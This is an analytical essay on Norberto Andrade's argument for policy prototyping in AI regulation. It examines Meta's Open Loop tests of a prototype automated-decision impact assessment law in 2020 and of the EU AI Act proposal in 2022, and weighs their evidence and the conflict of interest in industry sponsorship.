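# Norberto Andrade's case for policy prototyping in AI governance

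## What is policy prototyping, and why does Andrade argue for it?

Policy prototyping means testing a draft rule on a small group of those it would bind, to improve it before adoption. In autumn 2020, the software company Feedzai tried out a prototype law on automated decisions, a text written like a statute but used only for testing and without legal force. Feedzai makes a system that estimates the risk of fraud when someone applies for a bank account, and the draft required an assessment of the risks to people's rights before such a system goes into use. Feedzai wrote that a wrong refusal does an applicant economic harm, and that refusals might fall more heavily on some groups than on others, such as by age or place of residence. It listed its countermeasures, including monthly checks for bias. It also noted a weakness in the draft, which gave no guidance on how to judge whether countermeasures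 work and so left companies a good deal of discretion. In *AI Impact Assessment*, Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) describe the trial and propose an amendment that would also require companies to explain why they think their measures are adequate.

Norberto Andrade holds a doctorate in law and worked for the European Commission's research centre and for Mozilla before he joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2016, according to IE University's profile, *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*. He was Meta's director of AI policy until 2023. In 2020 he founded Open Loop, a Meta programme that tests rules for AI and other new technologies with the companies that would have to follow them, and he led it until 2024. He now heads a consultancy, POLIPRO.AI. He made his case for such testing while working for a company with a large stake in the content of AI law.

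Verena Kontschieder, Andrade's co-author on the 2021 report, came to the subject from design. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Verena Kontschieder*, she had done policy-design work for organizations including the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund, and had been a visiting researcher at Stanford's Center for Design Research. Her doctoral research was on policy labs, small government units that try out new ways of making policy, according to Open Law Lab's *Sketching the rise of government policy labs* (2018). She also helped start a conference at Stanford in November 2018. Her essay for it, in the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Prototyping for policy*, contains much of the later argument, in places almost word for word, and also doubts that the 2021 report mostly leaves out.

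### The argument for testing before adoption

Andrade and Kontschieder start from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". They conclude that a law is a means to a policy goal, which it pursues by making certain people or organisations, its norm addressees, do something or refrain from something. This goes a little further than Fuller's definition, which mentions no goal, but the rest of the argument needs it because one can ask whether a means works.

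That question is hard to answer before a law is in force, and Andrade and Kontschieder think it is hardest for laws on new technology. Andrade, Anttila and colleagues later gave a fuller reason in *Learning From The Past* (2022), which is the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, regulators can still steer it but know too little about its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is too entrenched to steer. The paper's example is the internet, which began as an American defence project and went on to spread both information and disinformation in ways that few people had foreseen. Andrade and his colleagues think the effects of a rule are just as hard to anticipate as those of the technology. That may be true, but a test helps much more with the effects of the rule, because a handful of companies can show within weeks how they read it but not how their products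 will affect society over ten years.

Andrade also argues that legislators debate drafts at length but seldom test them, so laws usually come into force before anyone knows whether they are fit for purpose. Kontschieder was more guarded about this in a 2018 essay for the Stanford Legal Design Lab. She pointed out that governments have run pilots since the 1960s, and she treated Finland's two-year experiment with a basic income for unemployed people as a policy prototype. But a pilot tends to be an established and finite scheme, and she thought something earlier and rougher was missing, made to learn and not just to win political support for an idea.

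Andrade and Kontschieder argue that a bad law can be expensive to comply with and enforce, and that it can also lead to missed opportunities, infringe rights and have unintended side effects. A prototype costs little by comparison. They liken it to the beta version of a program, which a software company gives to a limited number of people before general release. Testing a law with ten companies for a month, for example, could reveal an ambiguous definition before the law is passed and affects a whole industry.

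Much of the case for policy prototyping depends on whether a small, early trial can reveal the faults that matter. Such a trial can reveal ambiguous wording and demands that no company can meet. But a duty that protects nobody could easily pass if every company understood it and carried it out at modest cost.

### What the method takes from design

The 2021 report presents policy prototyping as an application of design thinking, the way product and service designers work. Designers begin with user research, observing and questioning the people they are designing for. They then build a prototype, which can be very crude. *Prototyping for policy* (Buchanan, 2018), a British civil servant's account of the Stanford conference, gives the examples of a product made in cardboard, a website sketched by hand and a service encounter acted out as roleplay. Designers then iterate, correcting the prototype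 based on what they have learned and trying again, often in short periods of fixed length called sprints.

Andrade and Kontschieder apply this approach to law. Their prototype is a draft statute, and their user research consists of weekly questions to the companies trying to apply it. For the sprint, they cite Kimbell's *Applying Design Approaches to Policy Making* (2015), a study of the UK's Policy Lab. A thorough risk assessment can take between three months and more than a year, so companies in a sprint of a few weeks can only simulate one.

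Kontschieder's essay explains why this would be a change for governments. Textbooks describe policymaking as a cycle in which officials define a problem, put it on the agenda, formulate a policy, decide on it, implement it and evaluate it. Evaluation comes long after formulation, and different people usually do it. Prototyping moves some of the evaluation into the drafting stage. *Design prototyping for policymaking*, a 2020 paper by Villa Alvarez, Auricchio and Mortati, finds that prototypes can be used at this stage to communicate, explore, evaluate and refine policy options.

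Kimbell and Bailey (2017), in *Prototyping and the New Spirit of Policymaking*, distinguish prototyping used to check a proposal against a set of requirements from prototyping used to rethink what the problem is. These aims can conflict. Open Loop's tests mostly check proposals, since the companies receive a text and try to apply it.

The analogy with design is strained because a rule's "users", the companies that must follow it, can't turn it down the way a buyer can turn down a coffee machine. A buyer's satisfaction is a fair measure of the machine, but a rule may be good although, or even because, the companies under it find it a nuisance. The people the rule is meant to protect are usually others. In the Feedzai case they are the applicants for bank accounts, who took no part in the test. Unlike someone testing a coffee machine, a company also has a reason to influence the result, because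 its answers may shape a law that will bind it. Kontschieder herself wrote in 2018 that it "remains debatable" whether policy should be treated like a product or a service.

Andrade and Kontschieder chose risk assessment as their first topic partly because their prototype law placed duties only on the participating companies, so a bad draft could not harm patients or consumers. That reasoning limits the method, because a draft that relaxed an existing protection, for instance, would put outsiders at risk during the test.

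Writers on design have raised further doubts about prototyping inside government. Kontschieder reports from her doctoral research that policy organisations regard a review as an admission of failure and that their staff avoid risk. She asks how much it would cost to learn from failures there, and what the political and social drawbacks would be. Buchanan likewise calls openness to failure "no easy sell in politics". In her experience, most design work affects only how a policy is implemented, after politicians have set its goal. She took part in one project that did prototype a change to legislation, but after two years an amendment to the Freedom of Information Act overtook it. Kimbell and Bailey add that a quick prototype may mislead people about whether an idea can work in a complex setting, and that prototyping may reinforce the power of those who already have it. They judged that prototyping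 was not yet a legitimate way of producing evidence in government. Five years later, Andrade and colleagues conceded that experimental design had not spread from the policy labs to the core of government.

Open Loop partly avoids the first of these difficulties, because when a company runs the test, no minister has to answer for a draft that fails. But this makes the worry about power more pressing, since a private sponsor with its own interests helps choose which draft to test and which questions to ask.

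### How Open Loop runs a test

Open Loop's *How we work* announces four steps and then describes five, the last being the report.

1. **Problem analysis.** The team establishes how far a policy has got and what the regulator wants to achieve with it. It then picks out the requirements that look unclear, technically unfeasible or costly.
2. **Programme initiation.** Open Loop assembles a consortium. Policymakers vet the outcomes and give guidance, academics supply expertise, civil society organisations speak for consumers and citizens, and companies do the testing.
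3. **Prototype design.** The partners write the prototype together with a playbook, the practical guidance that shows companies how to comply. They also draw up a test framework for judging whether the prototype reaches its goals.
4. **Execution and testing.** The companies apply the prototype and the playbook, and the team looks at clarity, effectiveness, costs, the impact on different stakeholders and unintended consequences.

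Andrade's launch announcement, Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), divides the work differently: create a prototype, test it, improve it, and make recommendations to policymakers. This version follows the designer's loop more visibly because revision is a separate step. The longer description better shows where choices are made. For example, its problem analysis lists burdens and obscurities to look for, but not requirements that look too weak, so a test built on that list is unlikely to find weak requirements.

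The problem analysis also produces a theory of change, a chain of reasoning from what a rule requires, through the outcomes expected, to the policy goal. The team starts from the goal and works backwards, asking at each stage what would have to be true first. For the 2020 prototype law the goal was to make those who develop or deploy automated decision systems aware of the risks and have them find ways of reducing them. The outcome that should lead there was an effective risk assessment, which the law called an Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA). To achieve that outcome, a company had to do four things:

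- identify the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- determine how serious each risk is;
- formulate measures against the risks;
- judge whether the measures remove the risks or bring them down to an acceptable level.

The chain is useful because an observer can check each link separately. If companies identify risks well but never rank them, only the part of the draft on ranking needs work. The chain ends with awareness and countermeasures inside the company, and does not cover whether fewer people then suffer harm. This is a large part of why a test of a few weeks could provide any evidence about the goal.

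In *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Andrade and Antonella Zarra, a programme manager at Meta, applied the same logic to a law that other people had written, the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act, so they had to reconstruct the chain. They "hypothesize", for example, that the legislator set quality standards for training data to make AI systems accurate and robust. This guess may well be right, but if it is wrong, a test can show that a requirement is ineffective at something it was never supposed to do.

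### What counts as evidence

The 2021 report uses three criteria to evaluate a prototype law. One is policy understanding, which is whether those subject to the law understand what it requires of them. The simplest evidence is their own statement that a definition is clear, but this is weak because people can confidently misread a text. Comparing what a company says about a term with how it applies the term to its own product provides stronger evidence. The testers therefore asked companies about key definitions before having them carry out the assessment.

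Policy effectiveness is whether following the law contributes to its goal. To judge this, the testers looked at which risks each company named in its assessment, whether it ranked them, and what it proposed to do about them. The companies worked from the legal text alone before they received the playbook, so the testers could also ask what the playbook would have changed.

Policy costs include the expense of compliance and oversight as well as side effects, such as less innovation. Andrade and Kontschieder say that a policy succeeds only if its goal is important enough to outweigh these costs, and that it matters who bears them. They could observe only a small part of this. Companies estimated the hours an assessment would take and named the staff or outside lawyers they would need. These forecasts came from people who had done a shortened version of the task, and they didn't cover the policy's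 benefits. The test also couldn't measure the cost of enforcement, because no regulator enforced the draft.

In 2022 the testers used the criteria of clarity, technical feasibility and effectiveness to find out whether the rules could become "clearer, more feasible and effective" (Andrade and Zarra, 2023, *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*). To test clarity, they gave participants tasks as well as asking for their opinions. In one task, a company sells a machine-learning model to a hospital, and participants had to decide which is the "provider" and which the "user" under the proposed Act. A wrong or hesitant answer is evidence of a defect in the definitions, even if the participant thinks they are clear. To test feasibility, the testers asked whether companies could produce data sets of the required quality and had them try to describe their systems according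 to the Act's rules on technical documentation. Feasibility replaced the 2021 criterion of cost, which is different because a company may be able to do something that it cannot afford.

Effectiveness was the hardest of the three to observe. Participants said whether they thought a duty would help to limit risk, and the testers inferred its effectiveness from whether it seemed realistic and matched the way companies work. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that the answers may be biased, because only AI companies took part and the Act would probably bind them, and that companies may overestimate or underestimate their own ability to comply. The bias matters less for clarity, because there the test measures the companies' own confusion. A company's opinion is much weaker evidence of whether a duty would protect a patient in that hospital.

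## What did the first test, with ten start-ups, find?

Open Loop's first European test ran from September to November 2020. Facebook designed and ran it with the consulting firm Considerati. Ten companies took part, all start-ups or young firms still growing, and each chose one of its own AI products that affects people. The products included Feedzai's fraud detection, Reface's face-swapping app, Rogervoice's telephone service for deaf people, and Evo's system for setting prices and managing stock for other companies. According to Andrade and Kontschieder, no company had to reveal confidential information, and the organisers promised not to judge anyone's product.

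### The four weeks

The core of the prototype law was Article 4. It put duties on the "user", which here meant the organisation that deploys an automated decision system, not the person sitting in front of it. The article had five paragraphs:

1. Before deployment, the user assesses the system's risks to people's rights and freedoms.
2. If a high risk is likely, the user carries out an ADIA.
3. An ADIA is required in any case where there is potential for unfair bias or discrimination, potential for people to lose control or agency, or large-scale use that may affect communities or society.
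4. The ADIA contains at least a description of the system, an assessment of the training data, an assessment of the risks, and the measures planned against them.
5. If a high risk remains that the user cannot or will not reduce, it consults the supervisory authority before deployment.

In the first week the companies read the law and answered questions about its main terms. More than half had assessed risks before, mostly through the Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for high-risk data processing. Reface and the translation company Unbabel took part only in the first week, which left eight companies. In the second week these companies simulated an ADIA by filling in a template for each of the four parts. In the third they considered whether the requirements had been clear, useful and applicable to their business. In the fourth they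 received the playbook and said what they would have done differently with it.

The companies answered weekly surveys and used a smartphone app of the kind product researchers use to follow people through a task. Some questions were multiple choice or rating scales, and others could be answered freely in text, audio, video or a flowchart. The companies could also comment on the draft law and edit it throughout.

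RiAtlas, an Italian digital-health start-up, assessed a tool that monitors patients at home after hospital treatment, for instance between rounds of chemotherapy. The tool combines symptoms that patients report in an app with vital signs from a smartwatch. It then suggests codes from a World Health Organization classification to describe how well each patient is functioning, and a doctor accepts, changes or discards each suggestion. RiAtlas described how it had built the tool, from training on hospital records to a clinical trial. It was very confident that it could identify risks, but less confident that it could judge whether its countermeasures were adequate. Using the playbook, it found two more risks. An insurer might use the tool's results to tailor policies to individuals, and the classification could make access to care less equal, because it helps to determine what care a patient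 needs.

### What the companies understood

Participants said the text was clear, but only half were confident they could carry out its requirements. Their answers on individual terms help to explain why. For example, the draft required an ADIA for "large scale" automated decisions, but the companies measured scale in different ways. Allegro.ai, which supplies tools for building AI models, counted a customer's annotated data entries and set the threshold at one million. Unbabel counted words. Irida Labs, whose software analyses video, considered how many people a camera films and for how long. A company that counts data entries and a regulator that counts people could easily disagree about whether the duty applies.

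Allegro.ai did not see itself as a "developer" or a "user", because it provides the infrastructure its customers use to build their systems. One participant pointed out that the definition of an automated decision-making system, which covered any data processing that "facilitates" a human decision, would include software that only draws charts. Some participants read the three cases in the third paragraph as a complete list. NAIX, which removes personal data from documents, noted that it is hard to judge whether data are representative when nobody knows the true population. Another participant thought that judging this might require a trial in real use, whereas the law required the assessment before deployment.

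These are the test's most reliable findings, because a single company's honest misreading is enough to expose an ambiguity, however small the sample.

### Which risks they found

Every participant found some risks. Most were functional risks, such as biased training data or wrong predictions, which come from how a system is built and performs. Participants identified far fewer structural risks, which come from a system's wider effects on people and society, even though they all thought they had a basic understanding of "high risk" and the draft's introductory recitals mentioned self-censorship, loss of autonomy and political instability. Feedzai was one of the few to consider structural risks. It observed that people without bank accounts cannot get credit and so never get the chance to show that they are creditworthy.

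Most companies did not rate how serious their risks were. Andrade and Kontschieder could not tell whether the companies had overlooked this step or did not know how to do it, but the draft is a likely cause. Its theory of change required companies to rate their risks and to judge what risk would remain after countermeasures, but its list of what an ADIA must contain mentioned neither. A careful lawyer could have spotted the omission without a test by comparing the two texts, but the test showed that most companies did not rate their risks when the list left that step out.

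Participants most often estimated that an ADIA would take between 5 and 50 hours, a range too wide to be of much use for budgeting. All of them would involve both legal and technical staff, and some would also need outside lawyers. Andrade and Kontschieder found no sign that the duty would overburden anyone, and they give the overlap with the DPIA as a main reason. That overlap is less reassuring for a company that has never done a DPIA. The estimate also leaves out the countermeasures and the regular updates that the draft called for.

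### What the playbook changed

The playbook contained a ten-step method, a list of values that AI may affect, a classification of harms and examples of countermeasures. It treated risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. After reading it, the companies reported which of the ten steps they had already taken when they had only the law to guide them.

| Step in the playbook | Share that had taken it |
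|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | 100% |
| 2. Assess how it changes the existing situation | 80% |
| 3. Analyse the root cause of the change | 60% |
| 4. Determine the impact on stakeholders and values | 100% |
| 5. Determine tensions between values | 60% |
| 6. Determine the probability of a negative impact | 60% |
| 7. Identify changes and countermeasures | 60% |
| 8. Assess the consequences of those measures | 40% |
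| 9. Decide which measures to implement | 60% |
| 10. Implement and document | 80% |

Andrade and Kontschieder do not say how many companies answered. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, and exact shares of 40, 60 or 80% require a number of respondents divisible by five. Eight companies remained by then, so five is the most likely number, though eight would also fit if the figures were rounded to the nearest 10%. With five respondents, the difference between 40% and 60% is one company. The table is still useful as a list of steps that some companies skipped, but readers cannot use it to rank the steps by difficulty.

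All the participants said they would change their assessment after reading the playbook. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did not do a second assessment, and anyone who revisits their work with a list of hints will probably want to change something. The new risks that companies named, some of which match entries in the playbook, are more persuasive. Evo had not thought of personal autonomy until it read the entry on it. It then asked whether a system that shows shoppers the right product at the right price affects their freedom of choice.

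Evo's chief executive later reported in *An Open Loop Is Critical for Innovative AI* (Fantini, 2023) that the company had also changed its product, increasing the number of settings that people can adjust by hand by 16%. This is a rare sign that the exercise affected more than paperwork. But the new settings give more control to Evo's clients, whereas Evo had worried about shoppers' autonomy.

The 2021 report says that the law "in isolation was only partly successful", but a few pages later it says that the law was successful overall. The first verdict fits the evidence better. Most companies completed two of the four tasks in the theory of change, identifying risks and proposing countermeasures, which Andrade and Kontschieder call the most important. The playbook does not support the second verdict, since nobody observed the companies using it to rate their risks. Open Loop's *Automated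 Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, a later summary of the programme, is less cautious and states that the programme "demonstrated the effectiveness" of such assessments.

### How Article 4 changed

Andrade and Kontschieder then redrafted the article, and most of the changes answer something that happened in the test.

- The three cases that always require an ADIA became examples of high risk, because some companies had taken them for a complete list.
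- The phrase "unfair bias" went, since it could refer to statistics, to a model's fairness or to prejudice in the everyday sense.
- An ADIA must now determine how significant each risk is.
- The company must explain why it considers its countermeasures adequate.
- The company must assess whether deploying the system is legitimate and necessary at all.

The last two make the law stricter, and both follow suggestions from participants. One participant had proposed asking whether an application is necessary and proportionate and whether a less risky solution exists. The new text does not reflect every lesson from the test. For example, the report recommends making tensions between values an explicit part of the ADIA, but the new wording covers them only under the general duty to justify countermeasures. "Large scale" also remains undefined, even though the companies had interpreted it very differently.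 Andrade and Kontschieder report no second round of testing with the new article, so it is unknown whether companies would now rate their risks, or rate them well.

### The limits that Andrade and Kontschieder state

Andrade and Kontschieder name four limits and answer each. One is that the test had too few participants for representative numbers, and their answer is that they mainly wanted qualitative feedback. That is a good defense of findings such as a confusing definition, but a poor defense of the report's general claims about what kind of regulation works better.

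The programme lasted only six weeks, a format Andrade and Kontschieder say they chose deliberately. But the companies may have missed structural risks partly because they had so little time, and we cannot tell from the test how much the short schedule contributed and how much the wording of the law did.

All the participants were start-ups or scale-ups, so the results may not hold for medium-sized or multinational companies. The reply is that a law has to be workable for firms with few resources. This is reasonable about cost, since a large company can usually afford what a small one can. It is less helpful for structural risks, because a product with hundreds of millions of users can affect society in ways that a start-up's product does not.

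The most important remaining limit is the lack of enforcement. Andrade and Kontschieder say the programme was meant to document compliance, not enforce it, and they would like regulators to join future tests. In the test, a company lost nothing by admitting to a serious risk. If Article 4 were law, a company that recorded a high risk it could not reduce would have to consult the authority before launch, which would give it a reason to rate the risk lower. Companies may therefore be less frank once the law is in force than they were in the test.

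### Procedure or prescription?

The report's main recommendation is that lawmakers should "focus on procedure instead of prescription". Under a prescriptive approach, the law lists in advance which sectors or uses count as high-risk, whereas under a procedural approach, such as the ADIA, companies follow set steps to find and rate their own risks. The recommendation was aimed at the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which proposed to treat an application as high-risk if it was used in a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, in a way that was likely to create significant risks.

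Andrade and Kontschieder argue that a list cannot account for context and becomes outdated as systems change. They add that a procedure lets the law match duties such as human oversight to the risks of each application, whereas a list imposes all the duties at once. The participants offer some support for this. RiAtlas works in healthcare, which the Commission gave as an example of a sector, but Feedzai's system can shut people out of banking, which was not among the Commission's examples.

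But the idea of the ADIA came from Facebook, which had proposed it to the Commission in June 2020, three months before the test began. In *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020), which announced that submission, Facebook objected to the Commission's plan for regulators or outside auditors to check high-risk systems before deployment. It preferred that companies assess their own risks and that regulators step in when a company failed to do this properly or to reduce the risks it had found. At that point Facebook asked the Commission to define the high-risk sectors and subsectors precisely, whereas the 2021 report called lists of high-risk sectors rigid.

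No company in the test tried to apply a prescriptive rule, so the results suggest that small companies can at least partly follow a procedure, but not that a procedure works better than such a rule. The test could easily have compared the two. Half the companies could have applied the White Paper's criteria to their products while the other half used the ADIA, and independent experts could have judged which group classified its products more accurately.

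Some of the results count against the recommendation. A procedural law depends on companies to rate their own risks, and most participants skipped that step. The test also did not examine whether a company would decide by itself that it needed an ADIA, because the organisers asked every participant to do one. The report urges lawmakers to specify "clearly and narrowly" which types of risk they mean, and warns that a law requiring "moral imagination" may be unclear. This advice would make the law more prescriptive about harms, though not about sectors.

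The two approaches can be combined. Andrade and Kontschieder accept in an endnote that a list may create a presumption of high risk, provided that the company makes the final determination. They therefore disagree with the Commission largely about who should make that determination, and a test among companies is poorly suited to settling that question.

Other respondents to the White Paper wanted limits that no self-assessment could override. EDRi (2020), a European network of digital rights groups, asked for clear legal limits and a focus on impermissible uses. Access Now (2020), another digital rights organisation, wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments and bans on some applications. The EU AI Act as adopted does rely on a list. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates, which is high-risk because of an annex to the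 Act.

### Can a regulated company fund the test?

In its June 2020 announcement, Facebook called AI a core technology for the company, used for everything from ranking posts to tackling hate speech. It therefore had a direct interest in whether Europe chose self-assessment or prior checks, and it paid for a test of the option it preferred. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises this objection more generally, arguing that AI companies directly influence the evidence used to make regulation, and that an industry facing regulation has an interest in distorting that evidence to deny risks and delay action. Open Loop's later conclusions on simplifying EU digital rules give the worry some support. They call for "urgent and ambitious reform" and a move away from what Open Loop describes as a "zero-risk" model of enforcement, which would suit Meta well.

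The standard answer from think tanks with technology funding is that judging an analysis by who paid for it is an ad hominem attack that evades the substance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave this answer when the Dutch research organisation SOMO asked about its donors. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* replies that this ignores how corporate influence works, and points to the many research and policy organisations that technology companies fund.

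The substance of the ADIA test is easier to defend than that of most sponsored research. The report prints the whole prototype law and playbook, so anyone can repeat the exercise. It records failures that do not help Facebook's case, such as the missed structural risks, and includes participants' proposals for stricter duties. Andrade and Kontschieder also invite lawmakers to run larger tests, with or without Open Loop. There is little reason to suspect that anyone invented the confusion over "large scale".

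The defence is weaker for the recommendation on procedure, because the choice to test only Facebook's own proposal meant that the results could not show the Commission's to be better. Readers also see only selected quotations, not the full set of answers.

A company can fund research without controlling it. In Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election, outside academics controlled the research design and the interpretation of the results, while Meta could refuse on certain grounds such as users' privacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. In the ADIA test, by contrast, Facebook helped write the law and design and run the trial, and one of its employees co-wrote the report.

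## What did testing the EU AI Act proposal add?

Open Loop's second European test covered a real bill, the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. In the summer of 2022, the European Parliament and the member states were still working on amendments, so they could correct any fault the test found. Five times as many companies took part as in 2020, but each did much less with the text.

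### Who took part

Meta ran the test over three weeks in June and July 2022. Its partners were the Malta Digital Innovation Authority and Estonia's ministries of justice and of economic affairs and communications. Andrade and Zarra report that 62 people from 53 companies wrote 2,966 posts on a closed online forum, or about 48 per person. A post could be a multiple-choice answer or a comment in a discussion, and moderators asked follow-up questions.

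Sixteen of the companies had fewer than 10 employees, 26 were small firms, seven were medium-sized and four had more than 250 employees. To qualify, a company had to do business in the EU and develop AI products that the Act might cover. Most joined after a personal invitation. Evo, Irida Labs and NAIX had already taken part in the 2020 test.

Andrade and Zarra use the word "company" loosely, since their list includes two law firms and a Lithuanian university. At least five participants sold AI governance products, which help other firms control their AI systems and comply with the law. These participants could gain customers from a demanding Act, so not everyone on the forum had a reason to want weaker rules.

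### What they said about the five topics

The proposed AI Act put most duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system or has one developed in order to market it or use it under its own name. It put fewer on the "user", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. When asked which roles applied to them, 23 of 49 respondents chose only "provider" and one chose only "user". Andrade and Zarra take this as a sign that the definitions are clear, but they say in an endnote that they did not check whether respondents had chosen correctly.

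Of 48 respondents, 45% said the distinction between a user and a provider is not always clear. LearnerShape, for instance, sells its own AI product but relies on models that others developed, so it is a provider to its customers and a user of its suppliers' systems. Participants had less trouble with "intended purpose", the use a provider intends for its system. Of 48 respondents, 77% said they could describe it for their own product.

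In the scenario about a hospital that buys a machine-learning model, most participants correctly identified the seller as the provider and the hospital as the user. Several added that these roles might change if the hospital trained the model on its own data or built it into another system. Article 28 of the proposal addressed part of this problem by making a user who substantially modified a high-risk system a provider, but the exercise did not include that article. Participants also noticed that the proposal had no term for the doctor who operates the system or the patient whose case it assesses.

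A second scenario described an online retailer that hires consultants to build a system for selecting job candidates. The consultants use data from a marketing company and an open-source framework from a "social technology company", and the system turns out to be biased against women. When asked who was liable, participants named the retailer most often, then the consultants, and few blamed the maker of the framework. These answers are of little use for judging the proposal's definitions, because the proposal left liability for damage to other laws. The scenario also resembled the sponsor's business, since Meta had developed PyTorch, an open-source framework of this kind.

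Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks. Most of the 45 respondents said they understood the phrase, but a substantial number did not. Credo AI, one of the governance firms, asked to whom a risk had to be known, since a regulator and a data scientist would foresee different things. Most respondents also said they would assess risks even if the law did not classify their system as high-risk. They could say this without having to do it, and one participant doubted that voluntary assessments would be thorough.

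Participants found it hard to predict how customers might misuse their products. In one scenario, a company sells the police a tool that matches faces to pictures from the internet, and its investors and clients start using it on dates and at parties. Most participants thought the company could have foreseen this. Judging this was easier than the task in Article 9, because the testers had already told participants what the misuse was.

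When participants gave examples of risks, they mostly named causes, such as biased data or a model whose performance declines, and said less about how these affect people. The start-ups in the 2020 test did the same. Because the pattern recurred in a larger group, it is less likely to have resulted from who took part or how Facebook's draft was worded. The Act's requirements might need to cover effects on people more explicitly, or regulators might need to give examples.

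**Data quality.** This topic produced the clearest complaint, about two demands that companies considered impossible to meet.

**Technical documentation.** Article 11 required a provider to document its system in enough detail for others to check whether it complied with the Act. Participants were generally confident that they could do this, but worried about the amount of work and doubted that regulators had enough staff to read the documentation. Forty respondents split evenly on whether they understood how much detail they would need about their system's development. Some requirements seemed to be written for physical products. Translated, a language company, could not tell what the "internal layout" of software might be. Others pointed out that a company building on someone else's pre-trained model usually can't describe the training data because it never had access to them.

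Andrade and Zarra tentatively conclude that such a prescriptive law leaves companies too little discretion. Their evidence is at least as consistent with the law giving companies too little guidance. The annex listed many things to describe without specifying how much detail to give, and the participants asked for templates, metrics and further guidance, which would make the rules even more detailed.

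**Transparency and human oversight.** Most of the 37 respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Credo AI warned that a more explainable model may perform worse, and other participants worried about exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system. Most participants thought using an AI system should require little technical skill, but overseeing one would require at least an average level. This led Andrade and Zarra to draw a useful distinction between the doctor or judge who relies on a particular result and the risk manager who monitors the whole system's performance. The doctor needs to know why the system produced this result for this patient, whereas the manager needs figures on accuracy and bias. The proposal did not clearly separate these roles.

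Participation fell during the exercise, from 53 respondents on the question about data quality to 36 on the one about oversight skills. The later findings therefore come from a smaller and perhaps more interested group.

### "Free of errors" and "complete"

The draft of Article 10 required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and to have the appropriate statistical properties. The testers asked participants how feasible each requirement was. Participants found relevance and representativeness the most feasible, disagreed about statistical properties, and clearly rejected the requirements that data be free of errors and complete.

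Read literally, the requirement that data be "free of errors" would put a company in breach if someone had mislabelled one X-ray in a million. "Complete" is harder to define, because data can be complete only for a particular purpose. Wayve, a developer of self-driving technology, pointed out that a system with complete and representative training data may still be unfit for use in a new context. A company would then have to start again each time it took its product somewhere new. Andrade and Zarra say that the absolute wording would make it "de facto impossible" to provide high-risk AI systems in Europe. That may be too strong, since a court might have read the words less literally, but a small firm could hardly rely on that.

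The testers then showed participants a softer version that the European Parliament had been working on. Under it, data sets had to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", taking the state of the art into account, and as complete as possible. Some participants thought it reduced the burden, while others said that nobody could tell when data were as complete as possible. The law firm TGS Baltic warned that such flexible criteria are easy to manipulate and even easier to use as grounds for disqualifying a data set.

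The adopted Article 10 requires data sets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's online text as of July 2026, *Article 10*, shows no change to this paragraph from the Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments.

The softer wording was Parliament's idea. It was already under discussion during the test, and participants were reacting to it, so it doesn't show that legislators gave way to the companies' complaints. Eva Maydell, who was responsible for the industry committee's opinion on the Act, had called for "high but realistic standards" for data in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy*, dated 3 March 2022, three months before the test began. In their summary for Meta, Andrade and Zarra themselves credit the "best effort" approach to Parliament.

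The final text also differs from what one would expect from the test. It requires data to be only "sufficiently" representative, although participants had rated representativeness among the most feasible requirements. It contains none of the objective metrics they wanted.

The test may still have had some influence. Andrade and Zarra list Maydell among the programme's partners and observers, and Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, gave the keynote at its opening event. Politicians who already preferred the softer wording could have used the companies' answers to defend it. Showing that they did would require something like an amendment that cites the test, a negotiator's account, or a phrase that first appeared in an Open Loop report.

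Open Loop gives no such evidence for its claim that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations. Two of its four examples, setting up regulatory sandboxes and tailoring obligations to the level of risk, were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

### From "user" to "deployer"

The adopted Act calls the organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer", one of the roles that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps. The new word removes a confusion seen on the forum, where some participants took "user" to mean the person a system makes a decision about. But the Act still separates those who provide a system from those who use it. Andrade and Zarra had suggested defining when a user and a provider who build a system together become "co-providers", but the Act does not include that role. In April 2023 Open Loop published a separate report on the taxonomy of actors, which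 proposed an alternative to the Commission's list.

The Act addresses companies' dependence on their suppliers. According to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, suppliers to high-risk systems must set out in written agreements how they will share information and give assistance. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. These agreements could help a company document a pre-trained model, depending on what the supplier agrees to disclose.

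Here too, others wanted much the same changes. Maydell's draft opinion called for "clear value chain responsibility" and for providers of general-purpose AI to help the companies that build on it. The think tank CEPS (2022) called for clarity about who counts as the provider in several common business models. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, civil society groups responded to the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), which Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei had presented in April, before the test. The groups urged members of Parliament to support amendments centred on the people whom AI systems affect, the same people that participants had found missing from the list of actors. Because so many people wanted similar changes, we can't tell from the final wording how much any one of them contributed.

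### How far was it a test?

In 2020 the companies had at least simulated a risk assessment of their own products, but in 2022 they mostly read extracts from the proposal, rated statements about them and discussed invented cases. Nobody had to compile a data set that met Article 10 or carry out the risk management process in Article 9. Andrade and Zarra say they tested whether participants "were able to draw up" the technical documentation, but in the tasks they asked participants only how confident they were and how clear and feasible they found the requirements.

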